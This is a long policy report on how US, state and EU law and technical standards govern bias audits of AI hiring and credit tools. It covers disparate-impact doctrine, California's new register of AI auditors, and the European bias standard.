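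The best defence of the law is that it produced the first public record of such audits. Before 2023, outsiders depended mostly on vendors' claims and a few voluntary studies. Wright and colleagues criticise the law, but credit it with making more information public and creating a market for auditors. Researchers learned much of what they know about poor audits, including the missing data and the random scores, because employers had to publish the audits. Publication also allowed the Comptroller's staff to find 17 potential violations. The public record is an achievement, but it falls short of the law's purpose, and researchers can't tell from it whether discrimination in hiring has gone up or down.

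Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency keep every audit in a public archive. The archive would preserve old results, but an employer that considered itself exempt would still not register. The city could address this by requiring every employer that uses software to score or rank applicants to name the tool and state how it uses the output, even when it claims an exemption. Inspectors would then have a specific statement to check, and applicants would know which tool to name in a complaint.

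## What does the law now require of companies?

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish gaps between groups, but discrimination law determines whether those gaps are lawful. The main US statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Title VII doesn't require a bias audit, but employers can be liable under it for gaps that an audit would have found.

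### How a disparate-impact claim works

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither had much to do with job performance. The company lost, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991.

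A claim has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out. Suppose a woman sues the supermarket chain because its tool recommended fewer of the women who applied for supervisor jobs:

1. **Disparity.** She must show that a particular practice causes the gap. It isn't enough to point out that few supervisors are women. The auditor's finding that the tool misfiled bakery experience would help her. If the parts of a selection process can't be separated for analysis, the statute lets her challenge the process as a whole, which could matter for a model whose inputs interact.
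2. **Business necessity.** The chain must then show that the practice is job-related for supervisors and consistent with business necessity.
3. **Alternative.** Even if the chain succeeds, she can win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller gap, such as a retrained sorting stage.

An audit that reports only impact ratios helps with the first step. The other two steps depend on whether the tool predicts job performance and whether anyone has looked for a less discriminatory alternative.

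### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the federal government, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The EEOC enforces Title VII against private employers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked for the opinion.

The Office starts from the constitutional rule that the government may not discriminate by race or pressure others to do so. It argues that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that can lose a lawsuit over the disparity alone has a reason to adjust its decisions by race until the disparity disappears. To keep the statute constitutional, the Office treats disparate impact as a way of detecting hidden intent, so a company is liable only if deliberate discrimination is likely.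 It takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a Supreme Court decision on voting rights from earlier in 2026.

The practical consequences are large:

| Step | EEOC guidelines or statute | Office of Legal Counsel |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact should find out which part causes it | The plaintiff must show from the start that a specific practice caused the gap |
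| Business necessity | The employer should validate the practice, with up to 34 "essential" items of documentation | Tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed job-related, and need only serve a valid purpose rationally |
| Alternative | The plaintiff must show an equally effective practice that the employer refuses to adopt | The alternative must also match on cost, and the plaintiff loses if cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable |

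Many of the alternatives that a search turns up would fail the test in the last row. Upstart's monitor, for instance, leaned towards a fairer lending model that would have slightly reduced expected profits. A plaintiff who proposed a similar trade-off in an employment case would lose under the Office's reading.

*Griggs* is hard to reconcile with that reading, because the company lost despite the finding that it had no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the finding was doubtful, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Those facts justify suspicion, but the Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not simply the motive. The 1991 amendments are also hard to reconcile with the Office's reading. The Court had ruled in 1989 that plaintiffs carried the burden of persuasion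 on business justification, and Congress moved that burden to employers. A presumption that tests are job-related moves much of it back to plaintiffs.

The Office's argument about incentives is stronger. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which White firefighters had done better than others, partly because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was unlawful because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a suit. The case shows that fear of these suits can influence employers, but also that the law already penalised employers who acted on that fear without a strong basis.

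The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, supports the opinion and told Bloomberg Government that it "clears the way for a true meritocracy" (*DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026). But the National Women's Law Center argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that only Congress and the courts can change the law. A group of former EEOC leaders called the opinion "legally flawed" and warned that it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

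The warning is fair because the opinion does not bind courts. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, and states can enforce their own laws. The Office itself accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination, and that Title VII protects majority groups as well as minorities. An employer whose language model favours Black or female candidates, as several models did in the paired tests described earlier, could therefore face a claim from White or male applicants.

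The opinion's immediate effect on federal enforcement was limited, because a 2025 executive order had already told agencies to drop disparate impact. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that the EEOC had stopped enforcing such claims before the opinion appeared. The larger effect may be on what employers choose to measure. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that fewer new clients had asked them for broad audits of employment practices in recent years. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, warned against changing course too far, since disputes over today's decisions may reach court under another administration.

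### Have the 1978 guidelines gone?

The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, in November 2026, effective January 2027. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), such dates are only targets, and nothing changes until the agency publishes a final rule. The White House review that Law360 reported comes before publication, so the rescission was not yet final at that stage.

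Other agencies adopted the guidelines too, and the EEOC's action would not bind them. The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal hiring, has separately removed references to the guidelines from its regulations.

If the guidelines were rescinded, employers would still have to prove business necessity in court, but without an official method for doing so. National Law Review says judges may keep using the guidelines' validation principles, and advises employers to keep their records.

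A separate proposal could do more harm to bias audits because it would end the guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an auditor may be unable to calculate a selection rate.

The EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to stop requiring large employers to report their workers' race and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). When it proposed the change in July, the EEOC argued that making employers classify all their workers by race, without a specific complaint, may be unconstitutional. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove. The employers' reports counted employees rather than applicants, so they could not replace an audit of a hiring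 tool, but they helped investigators decide which employers to examine.

### Credit and housing

Federal agencies have moved in the same direction on credit and housing, where the legal basis differs. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, with safeguards so that defendants aren't held liable for a statistical gap alone. In January 2026, the housing department proposed removing its regulations on such claims, but that wouldn't overturn the Court's decision.

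Credit applicants are less protected than job applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not set out a disparate-impact claim as Title VII does, and lenders have relied largely on the Act's implementing regulation. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed that the regulation no longer recognise disparate impact. The change would remove much of a lender's legal reason to search for fairer models, as Upstart did. Disparate treatment is illegal either way, so lenders still have to check for inputs deliberately used as stand-ins for race.

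### The risk of correcting a gap

If an employer audits its tool, finds a gap between groups and does nothing, a plaintiff may use the audit to show that the employer knew about the gap. But if the employer corrects the gap by favouring one group, members of another can sue for disparate treatment.

Guidelines from 1979 gave employers some protection if they analysed their own practices and took reasonable action on any adverse impact they found. Employers did not first have to establish that they had broken the law. The EEOC rescinded these guidelines effective 6 July 2026, and Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence. Husch Blackwell points out that two older Supreme Court decisions permitting some voluntary affirmative action still stand.

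The legal risk depends on how the employer makes the correction. Title VII has expressly forbidden adding points to women's scores or giving women a lower cut-off since 1991. The supermarket chain could instead have the vendor repair the sorting stage so that running a bakery counter counts as supervision. That is much safer, because the repair makes the tool more accurate and applies to every applicant with that experience, including men.

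Choosing between two equally accurate models because one has a smaller racial gap falls somewhere in between. Neither model uses race as an input, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of a disparate-impact claim, which the Office accepts and under which a company can be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. If refusing one can create liability, it must sometimes be lawful to adopt one because it is less discriminatory.

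The timing of an audit also matters. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court objected to discarding results after candidates had taken the exam, but said that employers may consider beforehand how to design a test that gives everyone a fair opportunity. An employer therefore has more legal room to fix a system before launch than to reverse decisions about real applicants afterward.

National Law Review advises employers to conduct their analyses through lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege can keep the findings confidential. This is sensible for a company that wants to find its problems without giving opponents evidence. But applicants learn nothing from a privileged audit, and there will be less public evidence about hiring tools as more companies follow the advice.

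### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, before those duties took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* attributes the change to industry pressure and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, among other causes.

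The replacement law applies from 1 January 2027, although when the governor signed it, xAI's lawsuit could still have delayed that date. The law focuses on what companies tell the people they make decisions about. A deployer must give notice before using software that materially influences a decision about a job, loan, insurance policy or public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the software's role. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, as far as is commercially reasonable, to have the decision reconsidered by a human with authority to overturn it.

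Colorado's new law will cover more hiring tools than New York City's. It applies to any output that affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor, even if it doesn't outweigh the other criteria. The law gives rejected applicants better information about their own results, but it removes the assessment that might have revealed gaps between groups.

A small part of the old approach remains in the state's privacy rules, which require some companies to disclose whether they have evaluated an automated system for accuracy, fairness or bias. Only the attorney general can enforce the new AI law, and companies must usually get 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. Rejected applicants can still sue under Colorado's discrimination laws, and courts will divide liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A company can't use a contract to shift liability for its own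 discrimination to the other party.

### California makes testing count as evidence

California does not generally require employers to audit hiring tools, but its employment regulations give them a strong reason to. The regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decisions. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, what it found and how it responded. Good testing can support a defence, but if an employer found bias and ignored it, the test results may be used as evidence against it. Employers must also keep the relevant records for four years.

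The regulations set no impact ratio that an employer must reach, so a California court may give little weight to a report that would meet New York City's requirements. Results for the actual job, at the employer's own cut-off, would be more persuasive. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that legislators were also advancing bills on testing, transparency and governance.

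The state's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, require the businesses they cover to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. From January 2027, those businesses must also tell people about the technology and generally let them opt out. A business can refuse opt-outs from a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess how well people would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A business that relies on this exception will need evidence for it, which a bias audit could supply.

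### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on developers, before a system reaches the market. Software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or decides who receives welfare counts as high-risk under the Act. Developers of such systems must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, and take steps to prevent and reduce those biases. Where appropriate, the instructions for deployers must state how well the system performs for particular groups.

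These are duties to look for bias and act on it, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups and does not make developers publish an audit like New York City's. Technical standards are supposed to provide more detail.

The Act also eases the conflict between bias testing and privacy. EU law normally forbids processing data on ethnicity or health, though this ban does not cover age or sex. Developers of high-risk systems may use the protected data to detect and correct bias if that is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be adequate. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Amendments agreed in 2026 extend this permission beyond high-risk systems but keep the test of strict necessity. Auditors in Europe can therefore legally use, under narrow conditions, data that the EEOC now discourages American employers from collecting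 routinely.

Some deployers must separately assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who will be affected, what harm might follow, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. Amsterdam would have had to do this for its welfare model, but a supermarket chain that screens its own job applicants would not have to, even though its tool also counts as high-risk.

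Developers of systems for hiring, credit and welfare can check and declare their own compliance. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems may require outside assessment, and even their developers can often avoid it by following recognised standards. A "CE" label on a hiring tool therefore does not prove that anyone outside the company has examined it.

None of these high-risk duties is in force yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. European laws against discrimination already apply.

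### Where the law asks companies to consult people

Neither Title VII nor Colorado's new law requires a company to consult applicants before it adopts a tool. Colorado gives people a right to human review only after a decision has gone against them.

California's privacy regulations require a business that assesses the risks of processing people's data to involve the employees who take part in the processing. The business may also involve the people whose data it uses, advocacy groups and experts in bias, but it does not have to.

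In the EU, a company assessing high-risk data processing must seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". This is the strongest duty to consult in any of these laws, but it leaves companies considerable room to decide that consultation isn't appropriate. The AI Act's preamble encourages deployers, but does not require them, to involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations when they assess effects on fundamental rights. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty does not require them to consult workers and does not cover job applicants.

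### Two lawsuits that could change vendors' duties

*Mobley v. Workday* will help determine whether a vendor is liable for discrimination in its customers' hiring. The judge has ruled that the law can treat Workday as an employer because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves, according to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. The ruling allowed the claims to continue but did not find that Workday had discriminated.

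The Justice Department's opinion may have a limited effect on this case. Only the federal race claim falls squarely within the opinion, and the judge is free to reject it. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly did not address age claims, which are the basis on which thousands of other people have joined the case. The disability claims rest on a different statute from Title VII, and the California claims rest on state law. The next major step is the hearing on group claims in March 2027.

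If the plaintiffs win, vendors could no longer treat bias as mainly their customers' concern. They would have reason to test each tool as customers configure it and to ask for data on hiring outcomes that customers now keep to themselves. Employers would still face legal risk. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics study with Bommasani, told Dunham that the legal exposure lies with the hiring firm.

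In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants argue that Eightfold's scores and profiles are consumer reports, like the background checks that employers buy from outside agencies. If they are right, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act would require notice and consent, a copy of the report before an employer rejects someone because of it, and a way to dispute errors. Eightfold disputes the claims and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

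Unlike Mobley, the applicants don't have to prove discrimination or produce statistics about groups. If courts accept their argument, vendors that score applicants would have to show people the information they hold about them. An applicant could then discover that a tool had misread her experience, but not whether it misread women's experience more often than men's.

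## Who may call themselves an AI auditor, and what standards must they follow?

Almost anyone can sell a bias audit. The New York auditor that used randomly generated scores instead of testing the hiring tool needed no licence, so it could not lose one as a penalty. California will restrict some AI audits from 2029, and standards bodies have published rules for auditors and the companies they examine. Most of these rules govern how people work and don't set a limit on the gap between groups.

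### What financial auditors have that AI auditors lack

Proposals to regulate AI audits often borrow from the audit of company accounts.

| | Audit of a listed US company's accounts | Bias audit of a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Accountants with a state licence, which requires exams and experience | Anyone |
| Criteria | Published accounting standards that apply to every such company | A city's formula, the client's policy or whatever the contract specifies |
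| Independence | Detailed rules, such as a ban on keeping the client's books and a change of lead partner every five years | Terms in the contract, plus a short definition in New York City's law |
| Liability | Investors can sometimes sue over a misleading audit opinion | Rejected applicants have no contract with the auditor and would struggle to sue |
| Inspection | Regulators re-examine samples of past audits | Nobody does this routinely |

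These protections depend on one another. An inspector can't fault a bias audit for pooling 50 jobs unless a standard forbids pooling, and a licence means little if nobody looks for work bad enough to justify revoking it. Even together, the protections don't guarantee a good audit, since Wirecard's auditor worked under similar rules in Germany. Bias auditors also face questions that are partly about values, such as whether an impact ratio of 0.85 is acceptable. Accountants mostly don't, since whether a bank balance exists is a matter of fact.

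Business groups have cited the lack of auditing standards when opposing AI audit laws. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations. The groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it had no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. Their description was largely fair, but the bill they were opposing, AB 1405, would start regulating auditors.

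### California's register of auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

Registering will be much easier than getting an accountant's licence. Auditors must list any certifications they hold and the California laws under which they audit. They must also describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their standard procedure, from which they may redact trade secrets. There is no exam or minimum qualification, but the people on each audit must together have the necessary skills. The agency's website must state that registration is not an endorsement. The law doesn't restrict the title "AI auditor", so people who do no covered audits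 can still use it.

The rules on conflicts of interest are stricter. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, so a firm that redesigned the sorting stage of the supermarket's tool could not later audit it. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until they have finished. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law has no waiting period.

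The law doesn't treat reasonable payment from a client as a conflict of interest by itself, so companies can still choose an auditor they expect to be lenient.

Each report must give the audit's scope, the results and the evidence for them, suitable remedies for any deficiencies, and the audit's limitations. For bias audits, the most useful requirement is that the limitations include any material gaps in the auditor's access. Under this rule, ORCAA would have had to state in its report on HireVue that it had not tested the models or analysed the data independently. However, the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting evidence for at least ten years, so a court could still examine an audit after a company had removed it from its website.

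Enforcement depends on complaints, as it long did in New York City. The agency may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. The law does not provide for routine inspections or set fines of its own. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a report they have never seen. An auditor's own employees are better placed to notice misconduct, and the law forbids auditors from silencing them or retaliating against them.

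Licensed accountants must register too, but they can meet the rules on reports and independence by following their profession's own standards, including the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the state accountancy board, which investigates. Accountants therefore risk losing their licences, a risk other AI auditors don't face. But accountancy exams don't cover how to test whether a hiring tool predicts job performance, so accounting firms will need specialists for that.

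The register could also be expensive. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered that cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which could drive out small firms. The final scheme may cost less, and the state doesn't have to recover the full cost through fees.

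The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed AB 1405 and a companion law, SB 813. It feared that California would create its own regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That concern is reasonable for a vendor that sells in many states, but AB 1405 reduces the risk of conflict by requiring auditors to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

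### Which bias audits does the law cover?

A covered audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" a company needs to comply with state law. Whether a bias audit is covered depends on what the auditor examines and which law the client is trying to satisfy.

Suppose the supermarket chain hires three auditors. The first calculates impact ratios for New York City's law. California's law almost certainly doesn't cover this audit, because the auditor is measuring the tool's outputs to meet another jurisdiction's requirement.

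The second auditor checks whether the chain's procedures for choosing, testing and monitoring the tool are good enough to prevent discrimination under California's employment regulations. The law probably covers this audit, because the ban on discrimination is itself state law, and an employer that screens thousands of people automatically can't reliably obey it without some controls. Lawyers could still dispute whether the procedures are "necessary for compliance". Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits* (2025) reports that state agencies stopped short of mandating bias tests, while the employment law firm Littler, in *California approves landmark AI employment regulations*, lists anti-bias testing among the requirements. If Bloomberg Government is right, a company could argue that its testing procedures are useful but not necessary.

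The third auditor examines the chain's basis for refusing to let applicants opt out of the tool. California's privacy regulations allow this refusal only if the tool works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. This is the clearest case of the three because the chain needs procedures to show that the tool meets both conditions.

Health care may be another clear example. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 503, which the legislature passed in the same session. The bill would require developers of software that supports clinical decisions to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce foreseeable biased impacts. An earlier version would also have required independent audits and a public summary of the results.

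Journalists and campaigners should be able to keep testing AI systems without registering. The law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, and outsiders who test a system without permission rarely see its internal controls. Global Witness, for example, could repeat its Facebook tests.

Internal audits are harder to classify. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, but the register is for auditors who act for a third party. Read literally, the law would stop a company's own staff from auditing its controls and give them no way to register. Legislators surely didn't intend that, and the agency can issue regulations to clarify the law.

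AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that California has made independent audits compulsory for companion chatbots, to protect children. The state has no general requirement for independent audits of hiring tools. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw the new framework as a first step towards "more required or expected audits".

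### Verification organisations under SB 813

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. AB 1405 sets minimum rules for everyone who does covered audits, while SB 813 lets the state designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria.

Applicants must show that they are competent and must disclose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. Once designated, they must report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding that could affect their independence. They may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban such fees, though they would probably break its general rule on conflicts of interest.

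Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation, but an audit may help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A vendor accused of age discrimination could present such an audit in its defence, and the plaintiff could reply that the auditor had tested only for race and sex bias.

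Workers lost a guaranteed role while the bill was in the legislature. The version the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 would have created a commission to set standards, with one seat for a representative of workers' interests and another for civil society. The final law replaced the commission with working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. The agency has to consult labour, consumer and civil society groups only "as appropriate", so it could choose a standard for auditing hiring tools without hearing from any jobseekers.

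### What the technical standards govern

Companies often advertise that they meet a standard, but the standards cover very different things. Three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEEE, an association of engineers, wrote another, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting one to support the EU's AI Act.

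| Standard | What it governs | What an auditor would check | Limit on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | A company's system for managing AI | Whether the company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and impacts, and corrects faults | None |
| ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) | The bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the certifier is competent and impartial and spends enough time on each audit | None |
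| IEEE 7003 (2024) | How a developer deals with bias in a system | Whether the developer has recorded who is affected, how well the data represent them, and how it evaluated the system | None |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Ways of reducing bias in certain models | Whether the developer chose and applied suitable techniques | None |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Measuring and reducing bias under the AI Act | Whether the developer justified its measures and kept within its tolerances | Set by the developer |

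A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence about how a company manages its AI systems. The supermarket's vendor could hold one even if its tool misfiled bakery experience, as long as the vendor had a reasonable system for finding and correcting such faults.

ISO/IEC 42006 is the closest equivalent in AI to the regulation of financial auditors. ISO (2025) says that accreditation bodies, which check the certifiers, can use it too. Its table of contents lists rules on conflicts of interest, liability, technical knowledge, follow-up visits and complaints. Fourteen of the standard's 31 pages cover how to calculate the length of an audit. The length matters because companies that choose their own certifier have a reason to prefer a quick, cheap one. But a firm that only calculates impact ratios doesn't need to follow the standard, because it doesn't certify management systems.

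IEEE 7003 and ISO/IEC TS 12791 deal with bias directly. Under the IEEE standard, the developer keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias throughout the system's life. An auditor could use it to see which groups the developer considered and which it overlooked. ISO/IEC TS 12791 covers models that sort cases into categories or predict a number, so it applies to the supermarket's original screening tool but not to a language model that drafts rejection letters. CEN/CENELEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) adopts it for Europe. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, points out that the document is a technical specification, closer to a recommendation than to a full standard.

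### The European draft on bias

The European standard prEN 18283 is the most demanding of the five. It was still a draft in November 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards body. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) explains that the standard would require developers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list of protected traits in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They would also have to choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set their tolerances before testing.

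The draft also reverses the burden of proof, because the developer has to show that a system is acceptable instead of presuming so until a test finds a problem. Suppose a developer will tolerate an impact ratio as low as 0.8 and applies this rule by requiring the whole 95% interval to be above 0.8. Two of the earlier examples then change places:

| Selection rates | 95% interval for the ratio | Usual test for a difference | Test that the ratio is above 0.8 |
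|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 and 9 of 20 | 0.43 to 1.30 | No significant gap | Fails |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,700 of 10,000 | 0.91 to 0.97 | Significant gap | Passes |

Under the usual test, developers benefit from having little data, because even a large gap may not be statistically significant. The second test requires them to collect enough data to rule out a gap they have called unacceptable. New York City could adopt the second test without waiting for Europe.

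The draft has three serious weaknesses. It lets developers choose their own tolerances, so a developer could accept a ratio of 0.6 if it could defend that figure to the authorities. The justification goes into a "bias profile" that only the developer and the authorities see, so rejected applicants can't challenge it. The draft also requires testing of data and outputs but only recommends testing of real-world outcomes, so a vendor in pymetrics' position could test its models on a reference group and never find out how real applicants fared.

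### Do the standards require consultation?

Existing standards emphasize identifying stakeholders more than consulting them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company must identify interested parties and their requirements, which its managers could do among themselves. IEEE 7003 likewise calls for developers to identify the people a system affects. The supermarket's vendor might therefore consider applicants with limited hand movement but still not discover that the timer stops them from finishing the game. An auditor who wants evidence of consultation should ask whom the company spoke to and what it changed as a result.

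Outsiders also have difficulty influencing the standards. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that ongoing European projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The public can comment once a draft opens for enquiry, as prEN 18283 did in October 2026, but by then the drafters have made most of the choices. Reading a finished standard often costs money. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for ISO/IEC 42006, which is a lot for a rejected applicant who wants to know what a certifier should have done.

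### Personal credentials and the UK's plans

Individuals can also earn credentials. ISACA, an association for IT auditors, offers one in AI auditing to people who already hold certain audit qualifications. ForHumanity, a non-profit, trains and certifies people to use its own audit criteria. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors brings practitioners together, but it can't stop non-members from practising. In Europe, CEN's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) is a draft standard for a related occupation. Employers can use credentials to screen out unqualified auditors, but a credential doesn't show that a particular audit was sound.

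The UK government plans to develop professional standards for AI auditors before any register, whereas California will register auditors first and can add standards later. In a roadmap published in September 2025, the UK government proposed bringing organisations together to write a voluntary code of ethics and define the skills that AI assurance requires, in preparation for possible certification or registration of individuals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The public will learn sooner who is doing the audits in California, while the UK would have standards for testing applicants if it later creates a register. Neither plan gives auditors access to companies' data, which many auditors need more than a qualification.

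### Do standards reward paperwork over findings?

A company can satisfy most of these standards and still use a biased tool. Although pymetrics tested its models carefully before release, some positions still had adverse impact. Under BABL AI's 2025 criteria, Eightfold would have passed with an impact ratio below 0.8 if it had explained the possible causes. AB 1405's definition of a covered audit focuses on controls, so a registered auditor could approve a company's procedures without calculating any selection rates.

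European standards bodies finished the rules on management before the rules on bias. On 14 October 2026, the EU cited a standard in its Official Journal in support of the AI Act for the first time, and that standard covers quality management systems. According to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), authorities presume that products following a cited standard meet the legal requirements it covers. Developers can therefore use an official standard to show that they manage quality well, but they have none for showing that they have dealt with bias.

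Kim and colleagues argue for examining both the process and its results, because each gives only partial information. They borrow the distinction from accounting, where an audit verifies a company's records and assurance also examines how the company produced them. Examining the process is useful because a sound testing routine will also apply to the next version of a tool, whereas a measured gap describes only one version. An auditor can also learn from records of the process that a vendor trained 300 models and published the result of the one that scored best by chance.

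Kim and colleagues assume that a better process leads to better results, without claiming to have shown it. The premise is widely accepted, but they say that confirming it would take long-term studies in several fields. Buyers of certified products rely on it too. A regulator with access to hiring records could test it by comparing hiring gaps between demographic groups for certified and uncertified vendors, job by job.

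Until someone does, an audit of procedures should supplement the measurement of outcomes, not replace it. Certifiers could require selection rates for each job, at the cut-off the employer uses, before approving a vendor's bias controls. Vendors will object, often correctly, that their customers hold those records. A standard could therefore require vendors' sales contracts to oblige customers to share the records, with safeguards for applicants' privacy.
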